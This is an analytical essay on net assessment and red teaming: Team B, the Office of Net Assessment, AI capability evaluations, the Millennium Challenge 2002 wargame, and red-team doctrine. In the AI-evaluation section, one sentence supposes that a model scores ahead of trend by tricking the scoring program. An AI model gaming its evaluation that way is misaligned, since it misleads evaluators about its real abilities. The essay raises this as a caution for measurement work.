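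Most of the controversy concerned the panel on objectives, which is what people now usually mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it. The panel accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks as you do. American officials generally believed that neither side could win a nuclear war, but the panel concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could win one and were building the forces to do it. It also criticised the agencies' estimates of several weapons and of the resources available to the Soviet military.

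Part of this has held up. Soviet military doctrine did call for seizing the advantage if nuclear war came, and the warning about mirror-imaging was sound. The college at Newport had made the same mistake about Japanese pilots. Richard Betts, a political scientist, points out that almost nobody disputed that Soviet war plans were offensive. He thinks the panel confused how Soviet officers would fight a war with whether Soviet leaders wanted one, and there was much more evidence that the leaders were anxious to avoid war.

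The panel did badly on weapons. Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the government's arms control agency and later wrote a history of the exercise, said of its specific claims about weapons that "they were all wrong". The panel predicted that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was 235. Its treatment of submarine detection was worse. It had no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new way to find submarines without sound, but it reasoned that heavy Soviet research ought to have produced something and suggested that a system might already be in use. This argument could not be disproved, because finding nothing would only have made the system seem better hidden.

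The panel on missile accuracy also overestimated Soviet ability. Official estimates moved toward the panel's view, but by the mid-1980s the CIA had decided that the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles, was considerably less accurate than the agency had thought.

Pipes defended the exercise for the rest of his life and said that later evidence confirmed its account of Soviet nuclear strategy. The historian Derek Leebaert agrees that the panel was right on the main questions despite its mistakes. That defence is reasonable for doctrine, but the panel influenced policy largely through its picture of rapidly growing Soviet strength. Its members described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, and thought a dictatorship could spend on weapons without the limits that democracies face. Marshall took similar evidence of high spending as a sign that the country was exhausting itself.

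### Why a second opinion can make an estimate worse

Everyone on Pipes's panel already thought the agencies were underestimating the Soviet threat, and nobody set up another panel to argue that the agencies were exaggerating it. Paul Warnke, who led the arms control agency soon afterwards, complained that the panel's members had built their careers on alarm about the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner, a political scientist, argues that outside review was a sensible idea but that the government undermined it by letting determined critics of the official view control its membership and process. Bush eventually concluded that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy".

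It is tempting to think that a biased rival still helps, because readers can settle somewhere between the two estimates. That works only under certain conditions. Suppose the official estimate is too low by an amount a, and the rival estimate is too high by b. The midpoint is then wrong by (b − a) ÷ 2, ignoring the sign. It beats the official estimate only when b is less than 3a. If the agencies predict 200 bombers, the rivals predict 500 and the truth is 235, the official error is 35 and the rival error is 265. The midpoint is 350, which is wrong by 115. (The 200 is invented for the example.)

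When both estimates err in the same direction, moving towards the more extreme one always increases the error. This seems to have happened after 1976. A later CIA review found that the official forecasts from 1974 to 1986 had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. The agencies had underestimated Soviet missiles in the 1960s, and their critics were still correcting for that error after the agencies had stopped making it.

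A better design would probably have included people who disagreed with one another as well as with the CIA, and asked each of them for checkable forecasts. The prediction about Backfire bombers was wrong, but it was precise enough for people to find that out. Team B's members also believed what they wrote, unlike a devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue against a group's view whether or not they believe the argument.

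### Secrecy, cost and the closing of Marshall's office

Team B's records are now largely public, but most of what Marshall's office produced is not. By 2016 the Pentagon had declassified only one of the 25 net assessments completed under him. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, wrote that some of the office's products "went to only one or two consumers" (quoted in The New York Times, 2025). A secretary of defense may get franker advice this way, but outsiders cannot compare the office's successes with its mistakes.

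Defenders of the office mostly point to particular successes. CNAS credits it with recognising in the 1990s that China wanted the means to overturn the American-led order, when most of Washington expected China to become a cooperative partner. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of around $20 million, tiny by Pentagon standards. Marshall told his staff, "We're here to inform, not to please," and the office sent its findings straight to senior leaders so that other departments couldn't water them down.

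The warning about China was good, but it is as easy to overrate forty years of studies in hindsight as it is to overrate the archive of games at Newport. Scoring the studies fairly would require a list of the predicted threats that never appeared, and that list is classified.

For years, Senator Chuck Grassley pursued a different complaint, that the office had stopped doing net assessments. In 2020 he told the Senate that the office's director, James Baker, had said in a deposition that it had produced no annual net assessment since 2007 (Congressional Record, 2020). By Grassley's (2020) figures, its budget averaged about $17 million a year from 2007 to 2019, or roughly $220 million in total. Much of that money went to outside researchers, including an academic named Stefan Halper. The Pentagon's inspector general criticized Halper's contracts and found similar problems in others. Baker defended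 Halper's work as high quality.

In April 2020, after Grassley's inquiry had begun, the Pentagon removed the word "shall" from the directive that had required the office to produce net assessments. Adam Lovinger, an analyst there, had also complained about its contractor studies (Fox News, 2025). In a February 2025 letter, Grassley (2025) also alleged improper classification and asked for every assessment since 2007. The usual defence, reported in the New York Times, is that the office took on risky research that others in the Pentagon avoided, so some of it produced nothing tangible. That is a fair defence of failed studies, but it doesn't explain why the office would stop producing net assessments.

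On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, he reassigned its staff, cancelled its contracts, and gave his deputy thirty days to plan a replacement that fitted Hegseth's priorities. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, objected that the Pentagon would now concentrate on short-term problems and understand Chinese strategy less well.

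The Washington Post reported that October that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, with a smaller budget. Its standing since then is unclear. In August 2026, the Pentagon's list of senior posts, *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), by the Historical Office of the Office of the Secretary of War, still showed both the office and the director's post as disestablished. A smaller office may exist without a director of the old rank, or the historians may not have recorded the change.

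### Comparing both sides in AI

RAND has a narrower version of the method called net technical assessment, which concerns competition in a technology rather than a whole military balance. People interested in AI risk have also looked at Marshall's work, and a 2023 essay on the online forum LessWrong drew lessons from it. (The American military later used the phrase "operational net assessment" for something else, a system for planning campaigns.)

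Most AI evaluations measure only one side. A test may show that a model can break into a practice network, but the danger also depends on how quickly real companies can defend themselves. Suppose criminals need 40 days to turn a newly announced software flaw into a working attack, and companies install the repair within 30 days, leaving a ten-day margin. If AI cuts the criminals' time to 5 days, companies are exposed for 25 days. If companies then use AI to install repairs in 4 days, they are safe again, even though the model is no less capable.

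These invented numbers leave out the fact that an attacker needs only one company that was slow to install the repair, so the slowest repair time matters more than the average. A two-sided assessment would follow both times over several years and across different kinds of organisation. It would also compare the cost of an attack with the value of the stolen data, since attacks that lose money are unlikely to become common.

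A study can also compare people who have AI with people who do not. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic material.

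Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. In groups of about 77, that is four people and five. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. A further analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

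This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that roughly thirteen people using AI would have had to finish them for the result to be significant on a standard test. Models have also improved a great deal since then, and the trial did not examine defenders, such as companies that screen orders for dangerous DNA.

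### What a trend can date

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI used public evidence to compare the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview with the trend over time. Anthropic had restricted the model that April because of this ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in discovering flaws was less clear.

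To express a jump in months, an analyst fits a line to the scores of earlier models, extends it, and finds when it would have reached the new score:

lead = date the trend reaches the score − date the model appeared

If a model announced in April 2026 has a lead of seven months, the trend would have reached the same ability around November. The size of the jump depends on how fast the trend was rising. Seven months is a factor of about 3.4 if ability doubles every four months, but only 1.5 if it doubles once a year.

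Defenders can use the result to see how much preparation time they have lost. Finding a flaw helps those who want to repair it as well as those who want to attack, whereas faster exploitation mostly helps attackers. Epoch AI's findings therefore suggest that the balance may have moved towards attack. Restricting the model gave some defenders a head start, but the effect of the restriction would show up in repair times, which a test of the model does not measure.

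A trend line also needs earlier measurements of the same thing. Evaluators can plot how often successive models exploit a flaw because someone began counting this years ago. If a new model does something that no earlier test recorded, evaluators have no trend to compare it with. The behaviour may even raise the ordinary score. A model that gets the answer by tricking the scoring program would look several months ahead.

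Analysts using Marshall's method go beyond trend lines by considering how a rival will respond to its own weaknesses. A chart of Japanese aircraft losses in the summer of 1944 would have shown that conventional attacks were failing, but not that kamikaze attacks would replace them.

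## Millennium Challenge 2002

Even an analyst who has studied a rival for twenty years has to guess how it would respond to a kind of attack it has never faced. In a wargame, someone can play the rival and decide how to respond. In the summer of 2002, the US military ran its largest such wargame yet to test a new way of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general who distrusted the new methods, played the enemy commander. Within a week, he had sunk much of the simulated American fleet, the controllers had returned most of it to play, and he had given up command.

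Van Riper finished a secret report on 12 August, three days before the event ended. A redacted version is now public as the National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon released it in 2024, eleven years after Nate Jones requested it, as Jones describes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. The sponsor, Joint Forces Command, wrote its own 752-page report, which was not made public for about a decade. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) draws on the command's report and on interviews with most of the senior officers.

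### What the command set out to test

Congress ordered the event to explore the problems American forces would face after 2010, and required both live troops and simulation. It took two years and cost $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* reports more than 13,500 participants at 25 locations. About a fifth of the forces were live, and the rest were simulated on a computer network that joined 42 simulation programs.

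The scenario was set in 2007 in a Persian Gulf country much like Iran or Iraq. A rogue general had broken away from a weak government, controlled over half the country and sheltered several terrorist groups. Van Riper played this general with a staff of 90. Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell commanded blue, with 350 people. Gary Luck, a retired general, led the white cell.

The main idea under test was "rapid decisive operations", which meant winning in weeks a campaign that used to take months. Three other concepts supported it:

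- Effects-based operations meant choosing each action, military or otherwise, for its effect on the enemy's behaviour. Blue might overload a transformer to stop oil exports, for example, without wrecking the whole oil industry.
- Operational net assessment was a database and a method for tracing the consequences of an action through the enemy's army, economy and politics.
- A standing joint force headquarters was a permanent team of 55 specialists who would join a commander's staff in a crisis.

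Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, at first imagined effects-based operations as a "smart box" that would take in a problem and produce courses of action. By the end, he thought they depended much more on commanders' judgement.

The command's analysis plan defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising rapid decisive operations. The definition did not include abandoning the concept. Cash later said that he tried hard to make concepts fail and that some had, so the omission may only have been careless drafting. Still, nobody had written down beforehand what result would count against the concept.

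### The promise of free play

Van Riper had reason to be suspicious. In the command's previous large game, Unified Vision 2001, he had played a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep. At a crucial point the controllers told him that blue had destroyed all 21, although the blue commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future American sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the game supported effects-based operations.

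Van Riper complained, and someone at the command promised him that the next game would be free and honest. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, repeated the promise in public just before Millennium Challenge began. "The OPFOR [opposing force] has the ability to win here," he said.

Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, who both worked on red teams for the event, describe other warnings in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*. They write that independent analysts recommended scrapping the concepts because they had done so badly in smaller trials, and that the command replaced those analysts with its own. They add that the command rehearsed with Van Riper playing red and ignored the results. Both men are hostile critics, but the missiles in Unified Vision support their general complaint.

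### Red's plan and the opening strike

Van Riper's strategy had three parts, which he called ambiguity, anti-access and asymmetry. Ambiguity meant leaving blue unsure whom it was fighting. Red's general might or might not be acting for the country's Supreme Leader, and the terrorists, the pirates and a fishing company all had aims of their own, so defeating one would not stop the others. Anti-access meant keeping American forces out of the region or inflicting losses if they entered, with mines, attacks on transport aircraft and the murder of foreign leaders who lent bases. Asymmetry meant relying on weapons that blue would struggle to counter, above all chemical ones.

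Red assumed that blue could intercept any electronic message, so it used the radio only for urgent or trivial traffic. It sent its most sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights from the control towers to launch aircraft. The controllers' intelligence staff still expected red to switch to mobile and satellite phones once blue had bombed its communications. Red had to brief them at length before they dropped the idea.

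Blue gave red a list of eight demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper had already tried twice to open talks. The American government had recently announced a policy of striking threats before they developed, and he decided to strike first. On 26 July red rehearsed the attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and saw no reaction. Early the next morning it watched a second group of amphibious ships enter the Gulf.

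Red then fired missiles from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, all timed to arrive together. Zenko reports that the missiles overwhelmed Aegis, the fleet's air-defence system, and that speedboats full of explosives attacked at the same time. Van Riper told Zenko the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

The speedboats became the best-known part of the story, and Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* credits them with sinking nineteen ships. But missiles did most of the damage. Van Riper's report lists small boats along with fishing vessels, pirates, mini-submarines and captured freighters, and concludes that these "had minimal effects".

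### What the controllers would not let red do

By then the controllers had stopped red from doing several things it had planned, and more restrictions followed. Van Riper rated how much each restriction would damage the assessment of the concepts.

| Restriction on red | Controllers' reason | Van Riper's rating of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks on arriving forces in the seventeen days before play | Blue could not revise its orders in that period | Moderate |
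| No ambiguity about the general's loyalties in the first two days | Too few American officials available to respond | Significant |
| No night offensives, from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. | Too few blue staff for round-the-clock play | Significant |
| No shooting down of a chartered airliner | The computer tracking blue's deployment was short of memory | Moderate to significant |
| Orders from the exercise director from 29 July | Blue had not prepared the way for its landings | Very significant |
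| No chemical weapons | Out of character, and later too secret | Significant |
| Surrender of two island garrisons on 5 August | Blue could not gather enough force to take all four islands | Moderate alone, very significant with the other scripting |

Most of these reasons concern staffing, schedules or computers rather than what a real enemy could do. In one especially clear case, red thought of attacking an airliner carrying blue's troops, but the controllers rejected the attack because a computer had too little memory to rerun the deployment.

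Red had planned to lay mines and fire from unidentified merchant vessels before the American ships reached the Gulf. The controllers' first restriction forbade this, which let the fleet arrive unharmed but also put it where red could strike it on the fourth day.

The rules for night fighting changed twice in the first week. On 29 July the controllers wrote that red's ground forces would not start combat at night "but Blue may". Van Riper thought the night fighting had little value as evidence after that, although he considered the confusion over the rules a minor problem.

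Blue also had weapons that the armed forces did not expect to own by 2007, including a laser carried on an aircraft. Red had to document every weapon it wanted and show that its country could plausibly have it. The first 50 of blue's anti-missile missiles were due in 2008. Even if they had arrived a year early, blue fired 67 more than would have existed. Van Riper wrote that nobody should draw any conclusion from blue's success in shooting down ballistic missiles. He was more cautious about blue's other advantages because he thought the simulation was too coarse to show what difference they made.

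### Four ships destroyed, or nineteen sunk

After the strike, a retired naval officer reviewed each missile hit to determine which ships would survive. He had thirty years' experience in surface ships and had commanded a group that trained sailors in damage control and firefighting. He judged that blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships.

The controllers ruled that red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They declared several vessels fully operational that the expert had judged to be out of action. According to Van Riper's report, they worked out the smallest number of ships blue needed to continue and adjusted the losses to fit. He adds that the controllers' rulings continued to differ from the simulation's results in this way throughout the event, for air and land forces as well.

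Published totals are much higher than four, but they differ. Zenko gives nineteen ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Tanji's *Preparing to Fail* reproduces a report from the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon* that gives sixteen. Some of the difference probably comes from how people counted support vessels and ships that were crippled but still afloat. Either total would have been a disaster for blue. The controllers' figure was not an estimate of what red's missiles had done.

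### The controllers take over red

By 29 July red still had too many working air defences for blue to land troops safely. The exercise director began sending orders directly to the officer playing red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. In one message that day, the controllers said red's air-defence radars would stay on and absorb blue's attacks for about thirteen hours. If enough radars survived to threaten the landings, the controllers would turn them off between three and five in the morning. Their only comment on red's sea mines was that the mines were out there, followed by a row of exclamation marks.

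Zenko adds that red was not allowed to fire at blue's transport aircraft, among them the V-22, a large tilt-rotor that showed up clearly on radar. When Van Riper protested, Kernan told him he was playing out of character. Van Riper told his staff to follow the chief of staff's orders, stepped down as commander, and stayed on as an adviser.

Red had also planned to use the nerve agent sarin if blue invaded the mainland. The director refused because this did not suit the general's character. Van Riper replied in his report that he had used the character the command itself had written, who was clearly willing to use chemical weapons in those circumstances. When red asked again on 1 August, the controllers this time said that blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the event. Two days later, blue's senior adviser took control of where red's chemical weapons were located.

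Kernan later gave a third and better explanation, which was that real paratroopers had to jump on a particular day. In a war they would have waited for the gas to clear or landed somewhere else, but limits on training areas and aircraft prevented both. That is a good reason to keep gas away from the live landing, but it does not explain why red could not use it anywhere else.

From then on the controllers increasingly chose a result and worked backwards to the events that would produce it. Red put its general's location into the simulation on 1 August, but blue's sensors could not find him. The controllers supplied his position every day from 5 August until blue's special forces killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

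### Was the sinking a test artefact?

A controller told red that its attack would not have happened in a real war. Kernan gave two technical reasons for this view at a press conference on 17 September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002).

The first reason was that the simulated fleet was close to red's shore. The real amphibious ships taking part had to stay in narrow training lanes off the American coast, clear of commercial traffic, and the simulation copied their positions. Kernan said the navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon, with more time to react. The second reason was that the program controlling the ships' defences was designed for an ocean without civilian traffic. When the controllers added that traffic, the program began shooting at airliners and merchant ships, so they switched part of it off.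 Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, attributes the destruction of the fleet to these two faults.

Van Riper's report describes another fault in the simulation. Because of how its programs were connected, blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval expert recounted the losses without the hits from air-launched missiles, one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*.

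That recount is the best available evidence that red's success was not due only to a software error, but it corrected only for missiles from aircraft. If the controllers had also switched off defences against missiles from ships and the shore, the expert's second count would still be too high. Zenko's account of an overwhelmed Aegis system suggests that at least some of these defences were working. Kernan said he had not examined the losses closely enough to know how much the missing defences had contributed.

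The argument about distance is also only partly convincing. Ships farther out would have had more warning, and some would probably have survived. But the fleet was already inside the Gulf, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) notes that distances around the Strait of Hormuz are short. A reporter reminded Cash that the navy wanted to be able to fight in this kind of crowded coastal water. He did not accept the description, but agreed that blue's staff should have foreseen the attack.

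Other doubts concern red's ability to coordinate. The Naval Institute's commentator thought small boats would struggle to hit every large ship simultaneously, and that a first hit might have alerted the rest. This casts more doubt on the account of the speedboat attack than on the missile attack, which red had rehearsed. He also observed that couriers work well for delivering a plan in advance but badly once fighting starts, because they are much slower than radio. Red might therefore have struck hard on the first day and then struggled to respond to blue, but the restart made it impossible to find out.

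Bell's staff had only about two weeks to prepare to play blue, because the headquarters originally meant to do it had gone to Afghanistan, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*. Some of what looked like a weakness in the new concepts may have been blue's unfamiliarity with them. On the other side, red lost a dozen ballistic missiles on 27 July to defences that included systems not yet in service, and poor modelling made its best air defences easier to destroy than they should have been.

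The number of ships sunk is a poor estimate of what would happen in a war, and nobody can now correct it with much confidence. The failure of warning is far better evidence. Blue's staff should have learned from operational net assessment that an attack was coming. Blue's own intelligence summary of 15 July had described red aircraft practising over water, apparently so that missiles from aircraft and from the surface would reach a valuable American ship at the same time, but the staff did not conclude that red was about to attack. Cash said of operational net assessment, "Well, obviously, it failed," and added that he had seen it failing before red attacked.

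That failure came before red fired anything, so no fault in the modelling of missile defence could have caused it. Cash suggested that it happened because the database could not yet combine intelligence from different agencies and because the staff was using the database alongside an older planning process. Bell himself had sensed that something was wrong, apparently from talking with other commanders over the new communications network. If so, one of the command's new tools had partly made up for the failure of another.

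### Why it was reasonable to restart

Real troops were waiting at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, at Fort Irwin in California and on ships off San Diego. The large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the war in Afghanistan needed them. If blue had stayed defeated, thousands of people would have lost training time and the command would have failed to carry out the live part that Congress required. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective*, an online review of the dispute, quotes General Peter Pace, then the second-ranking officer in the armed forces, asking whether it was better to die on the first day and sit idle for thirteen more, or to come back to life and keep learning. The review is otherwise critical of the command but accepts this argument.

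Van Riper also accepted the reset, but he objected to a second round in which red could not fight back. *Inside the Pentagon* reported that he had played in enough of these games to expect a reset, and that his team was preparing for another round when the new restrictions arrived.

Kernan also defended the event more broadly, arguing that it was an experiment and Van Riper had treated it as an exercise. An exercise trains people in methods they already use, whereas an experiment tests new ones, so its organisers have to control the conditions. Cash added that Van Riper had confused the opposing force in a game with a red team, which starts work on a concept as soon as someone writes it down. Both distinctions are real, but experimenters control conditions so that they can trust the result, and here the controllers fixed the result as well.

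They might have avoided this by separating the live exercise from the simulation. The paratroopers could have jumped on schedule as training while the simulated war continued from the actual losses. Separating the two at short notice would have been difficult, because the command had tied the simulation so closely to the live forces. Kernan said afterwards that he would prefer to do such work mainly in simulation, where people can stop, reset and run a problem again.

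### Why the concepts remained untested

A win for blue supports a concept only if blue would have been less likely to win with a bad one. In terms of odds:

odds after the game = odds before × (chance of the result if the concept is sound ÷ chance of the result if it is unsound)

Suppose blue would win a free game 80% of the time with a sound concept and 40% of the time with an unsound one. A win then doubles the odds that the concept is sound. A loss cuts those odds to a third of what they were, because blue loses 20% of the time with a sound concept and 60% with an unsound one. In a scripted game, blue wins every time whether or not the concept is sound, so a win leaves the odds unchanged. The percentages are invented, but the result for the scripted game doesn't depend on them.

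The opening strike was therefore better evidence than the two weeks that followed, even allowing generously for faulty modelling. The command had good reason to continue the exercise afterwards, so long as its conclusions kept the two parts separate. It could have reported that blue's staff missed a major attack while red was unrestricted, then listed each restriction on red before describing how blue won. According to Anderson and Dilegge, the controllers promised red that the analysis would take the earlier runs into account, and broke the promise. That accusation seems too strong, since the command's final report does describe how red surprised blue. But Jones found that the report called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful".

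The command's public statements were worse. Anderson and Dilegge recall that its deputy commander declared the concepts validated, and Zenko reports that senior officials made the same claim for all eleven major concepts. The trade magazine SIGNAL reported that the event had "tested and validated" them. Van Riper had feared something like this after Unified Vision. In an e-mail to friends that soon leaked and was later quoted in Slate, he wrote that Millennium Challenge "simply became a scripted exercise".

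Some of the successes that officers described in public came from scripted events or events where the controllers had helped. At a review on 1 August, Bell presented a planned raid on a terrorist group as proof that operational net assessment could replace large forces. According to Van Riper's report, the information came directly from special-operations staff among the controllers, and people connected it to the database afterwards. In the September briefing, Cash told reporters about a commander who had decided, because of the same system, to go after a few individuals without using his conventional forces. He was probably describing this raid.

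An air force general told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. Blue did destroy some of these defences in ordinary play, but the claim should have been qualified because from 29 July red's radars were also following the controllers' schedule.

The bombing of red's last chemical store shows how a ruling can hide a useful discovery. According to Van Riper's report, the controllers ruled that the bombs were completely effective and caused no casualties. But Kernan and Cash, apparently speaking of the same attack, said the explosion would have spread the poison among civilians. Cash concluded that they should never have allowed the strike. This was an important lesson about the command's planning, but the official score recorded a clean success.

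Kernan was more careful in September than his colleagues had been. He said only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. Effects-based operations needed more work, and the tools for operational net assessment did not yet exist. According to *Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?* (2006), the command still rated effects-based operations as needing refinement on 30 October. In its final report, the command acknowledged that red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

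A scripted game could still test some things properly. One new system, which cost about $500,000, let the blue commander plan from a transport aircraft while staying in touch with more than 400 officers. He lost contact for only about fifteen minutes, while changing from the aircraft to a ship. Whether the equipment worked did not depend on whether red was allowed to use sarin. Van Riper thought the event might have helped to develop procedures, and he did not judge the technical projects because red could not see them.

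He also saw only part of what blue was doing. He criticised blue for making almost no use of propaganda, and later learned from the controllers that blue had prepared a good deal that never reached red. His strongest evidence is the controllers' own messages, because they do not depend on what he could see from red's side.

Even with this help, blue's campaign was not especially rapid or decisive. Blue needed 23 days to bring in enough forces and begin its offensive, and red still held the southern mainland at the end. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had written to Kernan asking what the military should apply to Iraq, which the United States invaded the following March.

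### What the popular story leaves out

Zenko argues that the popular account of the event, in which a maverick beat the system and the command cheated, relies too heavily on Van Riper. Zenko thinks serious trouble was inevitable because Congress had demanded live forces and simulation in one event, the participants disagreed about its purpose, and lines of authority kept shifting. Van Riper was also not neutral. He believed the new concepts were dangerous and might soon be used in Iraq, and he set out to expose them by winning.

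This explains the conflict better than a plot to rig the result does. But Van Riper's motives do not make his evidence wrong, and the command had asked for a red commander who wanted to win. Kernan chose him partly because he was "a devious sort of guy". Zenko himself calls the exercise corrupted, and told Jones that Van Riper's specific criticisms were devastating.

Bell, who had lost the fleet, admired his opponent. He told Zenko that red had "sunk my damn navy" and that Van Riper had done exactly what he should have done. Blue had relied on familiar American tactics, and red had attacked in a way nobody at the command was ready for. The army soon promoted Bell to four-star general. By his own estimate, he set up at least twenty red teams in his later commands in Europe and Korea.

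## Red-team doctrine after 2002 and the evidence for it

After Millennium Challenge, several military organisations tried to write down how to challenge a plan properly. An early attempt was *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts that advises the US defense secretary. The board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best".

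The board's panel used the term "red team" broadly, for devil's advocates, people who play an enemy, and experienced outsiders who offer independent judgement. It concluded that Millennium Challenge had been more of a demonstration than an experiment. Officers from Joint Forces Command told the panel they needed red teams earlier, before so much money and so many careers depended on a concept.

The panel thought the hardest part of red teaming was balancing independence against contact with the planners being challenged. A red team may start telling the sponsor what it thinks the sponsor wants to hear if it works closely with the planners, but if it keeps its distance, it may misunderstand the plan, and the planners can then dismiss it as an outside critic.

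One navy programme seemed to have balanced access with independence. Since the early 1970s, its staff had looked for ways an enemy could find or attack American missile submarines. They had steady funding and detailed access to the submarine programme, but reported to a senior official outside it who could order changes. They worked from physics and asked what was technically possible, so they didn't have to imagine how a Soviet admiral would think. Team B had also reasoned from what Soviet engineers might achieve, but then suggested that the engineers might already have achieved it.

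In another programme, small groups of young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees but no secret information built devices that might fool American missile defences. They used ordinary machine tools and commercial electronics, and several of the devices worked in flight tests. This is some evidence that newcomers can find things experts miss, although these newcomers were trained engineers. The panel couldn't tell whether the groups' work had much effect on the missile defence programme.

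The panel thought the most influential outside challenge to that programme was probably a 1998 commission on missile threats. Donald Rumsfeld had led the commission, and by 2003 he was the defense secretary the panel was advising. The panel showed that people had listened to the commission, but not that its forecasts were right.

### The American school and the British handbook

The panel wanted military colleges to teach red teaming, and the US Army soon opened a school for it, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. The school's *Red Team Handbook* dates it to 2005, while U.S. Army (2014) gives 2006. The school's purpose, according to U.S. Army (2014), was to help students escape the influence of Western military thought. Students learned to examine their own beliefs, understand other cultures, think critically, and resist groupthink, the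 pressure to agree within a close group. The handbook contains nearly fifty exercises, which are not official doctrine, according to its preface.

In October 2020 the school's director announced that the army would withdraw its $2.5 million budget a year later, according to Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020). The budget was one per cent of what Millennium Challenge had cost. The magazine Coffee or Die linked the decision to the army's closure of its Asymmetric Warfare Group, another unit meant to challenge conventional thinking.

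The Iraq war encouraged red teaming in Britain. The Chilcot Inquiry, a public investigation of Britain's part in the war, reported in 2016 that officials had presented the intelligence on Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty and that planning had been "wholly inadequate". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) argues that red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis. This is plausible for the weapons intelligence, which rested on poorly tested assumptions, but less convincing for the insurgency, because decision-makers had heard about that risk and discounted it.

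The handbook's earlier editions concerned separate red teams. By the third edition, in 2021, the ministry thought these were often too slow and expensive, so it promoted a "red team mindset", in which staff use quick techniques on their own work every day. It kept formal red teams for harder problems. Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and red teaming* (2023) describes a separate office that also challenges British defence strategies before ministers adopt them. The ministry has not issued a fourth edition, and the UK Resilience Academy's *Red Teaming Handbook* notice still recommended the handbook in April 2026.

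### Five techniques on one plan

In the earlier example, a navy has to land supplies through a single port within ten days. Its staff have finished their plan, and nobody has mentioned tugs.

A key assumptions check starts with the text of the plan. The team marks everything the planners took for granted, stated or not. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests looking for words such as "typically" and "would have to be", which often signal a hidden assumption. Here, one sentence reads "large ships typically berth within two hours". The team asks what evidence supports this, when it might be false, and what would then happen to the plan. Berthing in two hours requires a clear channel, a harbour pilot and tugs with crews. The planners have checked the channel and the pilot, but nobody knows who employs the crews, so the team marks that assumption as unsupported.

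The American school adds a diagram in which the team draws a line between any two assumptions that depend on each other. The team questions the assumption with the most lines first. This quickly shows which assumptions most of the plan depends on, but the number of lines doesn't measure how doubtful an assumption is. The assumption about berthing times would have several lines and the one about tug crews only one, so a team in a hurry might never get to the crews.

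In a premortem, the team assumes that the plan has already failed and explains why. For example, a team might explain that only a third of the supplies are ashore on the tenth day because the largest ships are still waiting outside the harbour. The ships are waiting because the tug crews have left, and the crews were free to leave because the navy had relied on the port company to keep them. In the British method, the team stops when it reaches a decision the planners can change. In this case, the planners could hire the crews themselves or bring their own tugs. In the American version, each person writes down reasons alone before anyone speaks. The group then collects the reasons one at a time, without criticism, and assigns someone to fix each problem.

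The quick British form of what-if analysis works forwards. The team writes the problem in the middle of a page, puts "losses" on one side and "gains" on the other, and draws branches from each. Losing the use of the port might lead to branches for mines, a dockers' strike and missing tugs. A team that thinks only about failure could easily overlook the problems that gains can cause. For example, if the ships unload faster than expected, supplies may pile up on the quay because the navy has too few trucks.

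A devil's advocate takes one confident claim and builds the best case for its opposite. The claim here is that the port can handle every supply ship in ten days. The advocate first rereads the planners' own evidence and notices in the harbour records that every large ship used at least two tugs. The advocate then looks for new evidence and learns that the port has only six qualified crews. The ministry prefers an advocate who had little part in writing the plan, and warns against a token challenge. If nobody takes the advocate seriously, the staff may trust a bad plan more because it has apparently passed a test.

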